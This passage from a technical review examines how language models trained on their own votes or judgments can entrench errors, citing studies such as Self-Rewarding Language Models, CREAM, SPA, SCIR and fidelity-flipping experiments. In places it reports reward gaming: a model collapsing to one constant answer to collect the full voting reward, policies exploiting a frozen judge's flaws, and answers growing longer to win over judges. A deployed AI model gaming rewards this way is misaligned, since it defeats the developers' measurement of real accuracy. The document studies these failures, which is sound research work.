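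A large fall must have another cause. The model may learn to give the same answer whatever the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the hypothetical example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its samples agree, so it receives the full voting reward every time. Shafayat and colleagues observed very similar behavior after the collapse on DAPO, when their model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

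The voting reward is equally high whether a model settles on one answer to each question or gives the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving the same answer to every question becomes more likely when training keeps supplying new problems, because that strategy earns the reward even on problems the model has never seen. On a small set, the model can settle on an answer to each problem, after which the reward stops driving further change. When the researchers trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's samples for almost every problem converged on one response to that problem, and accuracy stayed high.

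He et al. tested the effect of dataset size more systematically. They drew between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained for 600 steps each time. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. This pattern held when they repeated the 32-problem and 512-problem runs three times each. The policy also moved about twice as far from the starting model with 512 problems as with 32. The code results suggest that the threshold depends on the task and the reward, because certainty training on 279 problems still reduced accuracy.

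Freezing the labels separates the two failures more directly. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once, from the starting model, and used them as labels throughout training. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to that achieved with a live vote. A constant answer earns little reward under frozen labels because it matches the label on few questions. But the labels still include every wrong majority answer from the starting model, so an error like Saskatoon would earn the full reward in every round. Stable training therefore rules out collapse to a constant answer, but it doesn't show that individual errors aren't being reinforced.

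Developers can detect a model's drift toward a constant answer without gold labels, by checking whether it gives fewer different final answers across questions. They need gold labels to detect entrenched wrong answers, because the outputs otherwise look like those of a model that has become more reliable.

### Preference pairs built from agreement

Agreement can also supply the labels for preference pairs. Self-consistency preference optimization (2024) samples several responses to a question, prefers those whose final answer is more common among the samples, and trains on the pairs with a DPO-style loss.

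In the three-answer example, two random samples pair the right answer with the leading wrong one 40 per cent of the time and with the rare wrong one 8 per cent of the time. The vote gives the correct label only when the right answer is paired with the rare wrong one. So of the pairs that contain the right answer and a wrong one, 83 per cent train the model to prefer the wrong one. If the developer labels new samples this way after each update, that share grows as the leading wrong answer becomes more common.

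Even when the majority answer is right, the reasoning behind it may be wrong. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. The right choice is 0°C, but a model can reach it by claiming that all the other options, including 32°C, are boiling points. Training the model to prefer answers with a larger vote share would reinforce that claim, and the model might later use it to conclude that water boils at 32°C. The researchers also found that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning often contained errors even when the final answer was popular and correct.

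Their method, CORE-PO, instead estimates confidence in the reasoning. It asks the model whether the reasoning $r$ is correct and takes the probability of the reply "true" as a score $C(r \mid x)$. It does the same for the final answer $a$ given that reasoning, and multiplies the two:

$$C(r, a \mid x) = C(r \mid x)\; C(a \mid x, r)$$

The text with the higher product becomes the chosen text. Jang and colleagues sampled five texts per question and recomputed the scores as the model changed, while DPO's reference model stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy averaged over four math and science tests, with one answer per question.

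| Model | Untrained | Pairs from vote share | Pairs from reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.9 | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.8 | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Both methods helped, and scoring the reasoning helped slightly more on average than using vote share. On the hardest mathematics problems, however, its results were half a point lower than vote share's with Llama and the same with Qwen.

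Scoring the reasoning can catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning, if the model identifies the flaw when asked. It gives less protection against a confident false belief that affects both how the model writes the reasoning and how it checks it. If a model writes that Saskatoon is Saskatchewan's capital because it is the largest city, and also gives a high probability to "true" when asked about that argument, CORE-PO will choose that text over one that correctly names Regina.

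## What happens when a model judges its own answers round after round?

CORE-PO trains a model using its own replies about whether its reasoning is correct. Other methods use the model as a general judge of its answers over several rounds. A judge can reward a right answer that the model rarely gives, which a vote among the model's answers cannot do. But because the same model writes and judges the answers, training it on its verdicts in one round also changes how it judges in the next.

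### The self-judging loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed a loop that runs as follows:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, usually four or five in the experiments described here.
2. A judging prompt asks the same model to score each answer.
3. The developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and marks the first as chosen.
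4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The updated model becomes both writer and judge for the next round.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen one cannot improve alongside the policy. Over three rounds of training on its own judgments, Llama 2 70B got better at both judging and following instructions. It outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

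The quality of the pairs depends on how much more often the judge approves right answers than wrong ones. Suppose it approves a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Given one of each, it ranks them correctly with probability $a(1-b)$, reverses them with probability $(1-a)b$, and otherwise scores them equally. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, it ranks 63 per cent of such pairs correctly, reverses 3 per cent and ties on the rest. On the Saskatchewan question, a judge that shares the writer's mistake might approve Regina 10 per cent of the time and Saskatoon 95 per cent. It would then reverse 86 per cent of the pairs and rank fewer than 1 per cent correctly.

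### Stalls in smaller models

Later experiments with smaller models were less successful. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop on Mistral-7B with 4,000 prompts per round. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.7 to 12.6 per cent in the first round but had fallen back to 10.7 by the third.

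Most of the apparent improvement in an instruction-tuned version of the same model was probably due to longer answers. Its raw win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, but its answers also became 85 per cent longer, and its length-controlled win rate ended at 24.0 per cent, half a point above where it started.

Weak judging is a likely cause of these stalls. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the Mistral-7B judge was right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the instruction-tuned one about 60 per cent. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that mathematics has been another weak point and proposes judging each step of a solution separately.

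Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, also found that judging prompts worked badly with models of about 7 billion parameters, and that performance fell in the first round. They therefore ranked answers by the implicit reward, with the starting model as the reference. They prove that this version of the loop converges, because the labelling step picks whichever order gives the current model the lower DPO loss and training then lowers it further. The proof doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, so a falling loss is no evidence that they are.

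### Comparing successive versions of the model

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, CREAM, which compares the current model's rankings with its predecessor's. They reason that if two answers are about equally good, the two versions will often order them differently, and the model should not learn a strong preference between them.

The comparison uses Kendall's tau, $\tau$, which is the number of answer pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two versions agree on eight, $\tau$ is 0.6. CREAM converts this to a consistency rate $C = (\tau+1)/2$, here 0.8, and uses it to mix each label with its reverse:

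$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - C$$

Training therefore pushes the margin $m$ towards $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ and stops there. At $C = 0.8$ the target is 1.39, while plain DPO would keep widening the margin indefinitely. The published algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts, so within a round it softens every pair's label equally, including pairs that both versions of the model rank the same way.

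The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, social reasoning and arithmetic. In the runs with an outside reward model, that model also had access to the tests' training labels.

| Rounds of preference training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
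| Llama 3, outside reward model | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, outside reward model | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | – | – | – |

CREAM largely prevented the decline in both models. Llama 3 scored higher after the second round with CREAM than with the outside reward model. The weaker Llama 2 gained about one point with CREAM and ten with outside rewards, so consistency did not make up for poor rankings.

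Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of only 0.39 in the first round, which gives a target margin of −0.45. Training therefore pushed slightly against the model's own rankings. Llama 3 still improved by 1.5 points, which is puzzling because the gain can hardly have come from learning those rankings.

CREAM cannot detect an error that stays the same from one version to the next. If both versions wrongly rank Saskatoon above Regina, their agreement raises the consistency rate. Agreement is also weak evidence that a ranking is correct, because each version learned from its predecessor's rankings. In the second round the consistency rate was 0.92, but the model's ranking accuracy never exceeded 70 per cent. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two versions would have agreed on the wrong order for at least 22 per cent of them. With Llama 2, comparing against an outside reward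 model instead of the previous version gave better first-round results on four of the five tests. With Llama 3 the results were mixed.

### Spreading labels from a small seed

Another approach starts the loop with some trusted labels. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3 per cent of the UltraFeedback data. They describe the labels as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4. In each of three rounds, the trained model then wrote two answers to each of thousands of new prompts, used its own implicit reward to label which was better, and was trained on the result.

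To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method (SPA) finds the pairs on which the model is least confident and mixes their labels with the reverse. Confident mistakes keep their full weight. Kim and colleagues were aware that a model is poorly placed to find errors in its own labels, so they base the confidence on an extrapolated model with scores

$$h' = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

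where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the current and reference models give each token before normalization. Apart from a normalizing term, this multiplies every margin by $1+\lambda$, which does not change which pairs have the smallest ones. The extrapolated model therefore adds little independent evidence.

SPA raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.6 per cent, measured before any preference training, to 15.4 per cent, so the gain includes the effect of the seed labels. These labels provide outside correction on the kinds of question they cover. If they include no pair in which the capital is a smaller city, the model may apply its own rule to every such pair in the new data.

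### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can compare answers in two ways, with a judging prompt or with its implicit reward. When Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary loop on Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all new pairs in every round. They would disagree that often if either one's choices were random, and the judging prompt's choices were close to random.

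Their method, SCIR, trains on a pair only if both comparisons favour the same answer. For two judges with independent errors and accuracies $a$ and $b$, the accuracy on the pairs where they agree is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two judges with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 make independent errors, they are right 78% of the time when they agree on which of two answers is better. In SCIR, the labels on pairs where both comparisons agreed were indeed more accurate than those from either comparison alone. But SCIR also adds a loss that pulls the two predictions together and an entropy penalty, like the one Grandvalet and Bengio proposed, that makes each prediction more confident. Training two judges to agree makes their agreement less informative, and if they share a false belief, they will agree on the wrong answer from the start.

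SCIR worked well on chat benchmarks, raising Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent over three rounds, compared with 15.9 per cent when an outside reward model was used. SCIR also corrected for length and averaged its verdicts over four judging prompts, but removing either of these in the last round lowered the win rate by less than 1.5 points. The model's answers became more appealing to a judge model, but its accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent on general knowledge and about 36 per cent on grade-school mathematics.

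### Flipping the judge's verdicts

None of these comparisons shows how accurate the judge has to be, or whether the damage comes from wrong labels as such or from the way the loop reuses them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested both in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They define self-reward fidelity as

$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - \lvert o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)\rvert\,\big]$$

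where $r_\theta$ is the model's score for its own answer and $o$ is the score from a trusted outside judge, in this case GPT-5. When both scores are 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. The answers come from the current policy, so fidelity can fall because the judge has become worse or because the model now writes answers that are harder to judge.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and a set of safety questions. The model judged each of its own answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 84.8 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues then flipped a random share of the correct verdicts before the first round. Flipping 15 per cent of them, for example, lowers fidelity (the rate of agreement with GPT-5) to $0.85 \times 84.8 = 72.1$ per cent. In other runs they corrected some of the wrong verdicts instead.

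With no flips, the share of answers that GPT-5 rated safe rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent over three rounds. In the run with the most corrections, it reached 95.6 per cent. With 5 per cent of the correct verdicts flipped, the share rose by only 0.3 points, and with 15 per cent flipped, it fell by 13.3 points. With 80 per cent flipped, only 11.6 per cent of the final answers were rated safe. The switch from gain to loss therefore came at an initial fidelity between about 85 and 72 per cent.

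For comparison, the researchers repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge from the second round on. Both versions shared the same first update, and no labels were flipped after it. The table shows changes in percentage points. The first-round figures are the three-round totals minus the later changes.

| Initial fidelity | First round, shared | Rounds 2 and 3, current model as judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
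|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3 | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1 per cent, the flipped labels did almost no harm in the round that used them. Over the next two rounds, the model lost a further 12.8 points when it judged itself, compared with 0.1 with the frozen judge. At 76.3 per cent, the first round helped, and all of the loss came later. Since the experimenters had stopped flipping labels by then, the later losses must have come from the first round's effect on the judge. The frozen judge prevented further losses but did not undo the first round's damage.

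This is the clearest evidence in this literature that self-judging can amplify an error, because the two sets of runs differ only in the judge. But the evidence covers only one model on one task, the reported differences come from single runs, and random flips don't follow the pattern of a model's own mistakes.

Freezing the judge also has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the concern behind Meta-Rewarding, a method in which the model also grades its own verdicts and trains on those grades. The concern is that a judge that never improves stops giving useful feedback, and the policy learns to exploit its flaws. In the Llama-3.1-8B runs without flipped labels, training with the frozen judge led to 91.5 per cent safe answers, compared with 92.2 per cent when the current model was the judge, so freezing made only a small difference over three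 rounds.

### Why 85 per cent is not a general threshold

The fidelity range in which gains turn into losses depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8 per cent. Without any flips, its share of safe answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent in three rounds, and its fidelity to 44.4 per cent. It improved only when the experimenters corrected at least 30 per cent of its wrong verdicts, which raised its fidelity to about 80 per cent, and the improvement lasted only a round or two. Three stronger models improved steadily on the safety task. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen3-4B also gained, from 62.4 to 69.6 per cent, while the Llama models' fidelity declined. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing only the mix of training prompts could turn a stable run into a declining one.

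Fidelity is also hard to interpret without knowing how good the answers are. At the start, 89.9 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9 per cent, higher than the model's own 84.8. But such a judge would be useless in the loop, which needs good answers ranked above bad ones.

The collapse of Llama-3.2-3B may be an example. When a judge approves every answer, its fidelity equals the share of good answers, and here the two figures ended nearly equal, at 44.4 and 45.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also saw the two figures converge in longer runs that declined, and concluded that the model could no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones.

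### How damage passes from answering to judging

The loop trains only on answers, so it is not obvious why the verdicts should get worse. Zhu and colleagues explain it through the shared parameters. Let $L_J$ be a loss that falls as the model's verdicts come closer to the outside judge's, and let $\tilde g$ be the gradient from training on self-labelled answers. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the judging loss by approximately

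$$L_J(\theta - \eta \tilde g) - L_J(\theta) \approx -\,\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J,\, \tilde g\rangle$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and learning to answer better also improves the judging. Wrong labels can turn $\tilde g$ far enough to make the inner product negative, and the step then makes the judging worse. For example, let $\nabla L_J = (1, 0)$. An answer gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an inner product of 0.6 with it, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the judging loss by about 0.006. If label errors change the answer gradient to $(-0.2, 0.9)$, the inner product is $-0.2$ and a step of the same size raises the loss by about 0.002. The next round starts with a slightly worse judge, whose labels may turn the gradient further.

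Gradient measurements fit this account. Gradients from correctly labelled answers mostly pointed the same way as the judging gradient, while in a declining run the gradients from self-made labels often pointed against it. The same analysis suggests a defence that removes the part of each update most likely to change the verdicts. But the proof covers only one step, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof of collapse over several rounds to later work. Low fidelity also does not by itself guarantee that the gradients conflict.

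Preference training may weaken a model's self-criticism even when every label is right. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used an answer key to train Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics. One version learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another learned to prefer correct verdicts on solutions. They then asked each model to check its own answers.

| | Before training | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts |
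|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, per cent | 83.1 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Wrong answers that the model flagged, per cent | 67.8 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Right answers that it flagged by mistake, per cent | 13.4 | 10.2 | 4.3 |

The percentages correspond to 40 of 59 errors flagged before training, 21 of 47 after training on solutions and 19 of 41 after training on verdicts. These counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rate may have fallen because training removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, but that could explain only part of the drop in the solution-trained model. Even if the model used to flag all 12 errors that disappeared, it should still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60 per cent.

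The verdict-trained model seems mainly to have become more likely to approve answers, since its false alarms also fell sharply. The solution-trained model lost more of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it missed many more errors while its false alarms fell only slightly. In a self-judging loop, that model would label the next round's data.

### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

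In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a theoretical result that seems to point the other way. They argue that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model and protects against collapse. In their analysis, each round fits a new model to $n$ samples, and the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. This is the sequence-likelihood reward that He and colleagues analysed. It doesn't use a separate judging prompt, so there are no prompted judgements that could deteriorate.

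Let $y_t^*$ be the answer that the model finds most probable in round $t$. Fu and colleagues measure how diffuse the starting model is by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^* \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 2 if the top answer always has probability 0.5, and 100 if it always has probability 0.01. They first prove that a single round can fail. On the hardest problems, whatever the algorithm, the model remains unsure of its top answer on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. For several rounds, they make three main assumptions:

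- the class of models contains the exact solution to the training objective;
- the top answer has probability at least $c$ on every prompt in every round, including the start;
- its log probability exceeds that of its nearest rival by at least $\gamma$ throughout.

The bound after $T$ rounds has a lasting part $A$ and a fading part $B_T$:

$$A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

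Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}$$

The fading part shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the starting model losing its influence. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 25$, the sum $A + B_T$ falls from 15 after one round to 11.5 after two and 10.5 after three.

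But the lasting part also depends on the starting model. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. For long answers, $c$ can also be very small, because an answer's probability is a product over many tokens.

The more basic limitation is that the theorem bounds the probability that the final model gives to its own top answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they expect the resulting stability to lead to better performance. That holds only if the model settles on a good answer. A model whose probability for the wrong answer, Saskatoon, rose from 0.60 to 0.999 would count as a success under the theorem, but by the definition of entrenchment that rise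 would be the first sign of an entrenched error.

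## Why do wrong self-made labels sometimes do no harm?

Training a model on its own votes can make it more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. Wilson and Huang cite a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own votes on the test questions themselves. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, a vote of 64 samples was right 66.4 per cent of the time before training and 85.2 per cent afterwards. Even single answers from the trained model were right more often than the original vote. This could not happen if training only sharpened the answer to each question separately, as in the three-answer loop, because a question whose most frequent answer was wrong would stay wrong.

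Training on a model's own votes can also improve its answers to questions outside the training data. Wilson and Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training set. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13 of those, or 20 per cent. Chance accounts for some of this, since about 7 per cent of wrong majorities became right between two sets of samples from the same model. Of the 68 majorities that started out right, only 3 became wrong. Because so few of the test problems were in the training set, the corrections beyond chance must have come mostly from training on other questions.

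### One update for many questions

A training step samples answers to a batch of questions, computes a gradient for each question, and adds the gradients into one update of the shared parameters. The whole batch therefore affects how the answers to each question change. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed that question's output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. With 64 to 128 questions in the batch, the other questions' gradients together have most of the effect. This is the basis for the finding that a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in its output.

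That figure slightly overstates how small the change is. A step ten times smaller produced a change a hundred times smaller, so the measure of change grows with the square of the step. Shares of 0.09 to 0.83 per cent therefore correspond to roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the distance moved, which is still a small part of the total.

In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had both right and wrong answers but a wrong majority answer. Wilson and Huang calculated that the update from votes would still raise the expected gold reward on 82 per cent of them. Almost all of the helpful effect came from other questions, and it was as strong as it would have been if every label had been gold. A wrong label on the Saskatchewan question would do little harm in such a batch unless the other wrong labels moved the model in the same direction.

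### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and Huang split the update from votes into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere the gold labels would not. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by that of the gold update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

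$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}$$

Wrong labels do less harm when their errors are unrelated, because the errors mostly cancel. Suppose each right label moves the model one step east, and each wrong label moves it one step north or south. If the errors are unrelated, the model is typically $\sqrt{n}$ steps off its eastward course after $n$ wrong labels. If every error points north, because the model keeps mistaking the largest city for the capital, it is $n$ steps off.

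| Questions in batch | Wrong labels | Steps east | Steps off the line, unrelated errors | Angle | Steps off the line, shared error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 9° | 4 | 18° |
| 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 5° | 16 | 18° |
| 256 | 64 | 192 | 8 | 2° | 64 | 18° |

Shrinkage is 25 per cent in every row. A larger batch reduces the misdirection from unrelated errors but does not change the misdirection from a shared error.

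Real gradients have billions of dimensions, and gold gradients agree with each other only slightly. For a batch of $B$ questions with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong majorities, Wilson and Huang derive

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one question's error and of its gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are the average cosines between pairs of errors and pairs of gold gradients. If $\rho_e = 0$, the misdirection fades once the batch is much larger than $1/\rho_g$, whatever the error rate. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ cannot fall below about $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. Errors with a positive $\rho_e$ are coherent, meaning they push the parameters in a shared direction across many questions.

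Random flips are the simplest incoherent errors. If each gold reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. With 20 per cent of rewards flipped, the expected update has the same direction as $G_{\text{gold}}$ and 60 per cent of its length. At 50 per cent the expected update is zero, and beyond that the model learns the opposite of the gold labels.

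Training results broadly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when 40 per cent of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30 per cent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study they cite, wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes did more harm than random flips. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of such labels rose, by 1.5 points with a tenth of the labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

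### What the gradients showed

To test whether voting errors behave like random flips, Wilson and Huang stored a compressed gradient for every answer sampled from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From these gradients, they could work out the update that any reward would have produced on the same answers.

Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two gold updates from different halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. They corrected for this with

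$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{Y Z}}$$

where $X$ is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and $Z$ is the same for their vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831} = 0.997$. Across the five models, $c$ was between 0.997 and 1.013, and 1 was within the margin of error every time. The margins for the two Llama models reached down to 0.92 and 0.94, so a modest difference in direction remains possible there.

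The errors on different questions looked unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the errors on two questions was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a purely random reward. Gold gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. Even a cosine of 0.022 makes the sum of 256 gradients about 2.6 times as long as it would be if they were unrelated.

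The clearest test kept the error rate fixed and changed only which rewards were wrong. One version flipped gold rewards at random, while the other flipped them for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so that every error favoured shorter answers. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold, per cent | Alignment with gold, $c$ |
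|---|---|---|
| Gold, about 20 per cent flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Gold, about 20 per cent flipped by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Gold, about 30 per cent flipped by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Most self-certain answer as the label | 23.3 | 0.98 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Intuitor, adjusted for answer length | – | 0.97 |
| Intuitor | – | 0.90 |

An alignment of 0.29 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the length rule removed most of the useful direction. Alignment fell slightly short for self-certainty and the reward model because they give higher scores to a certain kind of answer on every question. The shortfall was larger on the two Llama models, where Intuitor's alignment was 0.76 to 0.79 after the adjustment for length.

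The damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their coherence, as the formula for $R$ implies. The reward model's errors were at least as closely aligned with one another as the length rule's, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction.

The error rate for voting is low even though far more than 7.5 per cent of majority labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37 per cent of the labels were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. When a model's answers are scattered, few of them match a wrong majority label, and the rest correctly get no reward. If the wrong majority answer has 3 of 16 votes and the right answer has 1, only 4 rewards are wrong. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, most of its answers match the wrong label and are wrongly rewarded, as in the Saskatchewan group, where seven of eight rewards were wrong.

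### Where the agreement ends

Two updates can have the same direction at each step and still lead to different models, as happened in this experiment. After 20 steps, Wilson and Huang compared their vote-trained model with one trained on gold labels for the same questions. The majority answer on MATH-500 was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes, and 84.5 per cent after training on gold labels.

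Single answers improved by 23.7 points with labels from votes and by 26.2 with gold labels. Votes therefore achieved about 90 per cent of the gold gain in single answers but only about a quarter of it in majority answers. Sharpening would produce roughly this pattern, because it makes the model give its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is. Some majority answers did change, as the 13 corrected problems show, but much of the improvement was the kind already expected from sharpening.

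Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow the gap, which suggests that unrelated noise within each batch did not cause it. Small errors that persist from step to step may be the cause instead. If the errors in successive updates were unrelated, their sum after $T$ steps would grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Over nine steps, it grew as $T^{0.594}$, compared with $T^{0.540}$ when the researchers gave each step's error a random sign. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.005$). The sum of the gold gradients grew faster, as $T^{0.762}$. If both trends continued, ten times as many steps would reduce the errors relative to the gold signal by about a third, so this accumulation could not by itself cause a collapse.

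Training on votes also showed early signs of entrenchment. The gap between the voting reward and actual accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when the model trained on gold labels. The vote-trained model was placing more probability on wrong majority answers, although its average accuracy was still rising.

The main gradient comparison covers only questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers, which was 164 of 256 in the first batch. It therefore leaves out questions whose samples are all wrong, where self-made labels are most worrying. Gold labels produce no gradient on these questions, but a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer unless the samples are unanimous. Including all 256 questions barely changed the estimated alignment, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection $R$ from 0.43 to 0.75. If Saskatoon is the answer in every sample, neither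 reward produces a gradient for that question, and only training on other questions can change the answer.

The training evidence is also narrow. Wilson and Huang trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, twice with each reward, and for at most 26 steps. The entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply after step 15, and they did not analyse why. They computed cosines between raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient before applying it.

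### Training only on wrong majorities

He and colleagues tried a more extreme case. They picked 32 competition problems for which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40 per cent of 64 samples, then trained the model on its own majority votes for those problems alone. The vote was right on one or two problems in some early steps, and on none after step 100. The reward for matching the vote kept rising, so the model was settling on its wrong answers. Its accuracy still improved on two separate sets of contest problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

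Averaging over right labels cannot explain this, because hardly any labels were right. The gradient measurements suggest a possible explanation. If the difference between the vote gradient and the gold gradient is unrelated from one question to the next, the vote gradients must share something useful even on questions with wrong majorities. Wilson and Huang found that vote gradients on such questions were aligned with one another, with an average cosine of 0.009. What they share may have little to do with the correct answer. About a third of the untrained model's responses contained no final answer that the program could read, and these responses scored 0 under both rewards. Training on either reward would therefore teach the model to finish its solution and put the answer in the right place.

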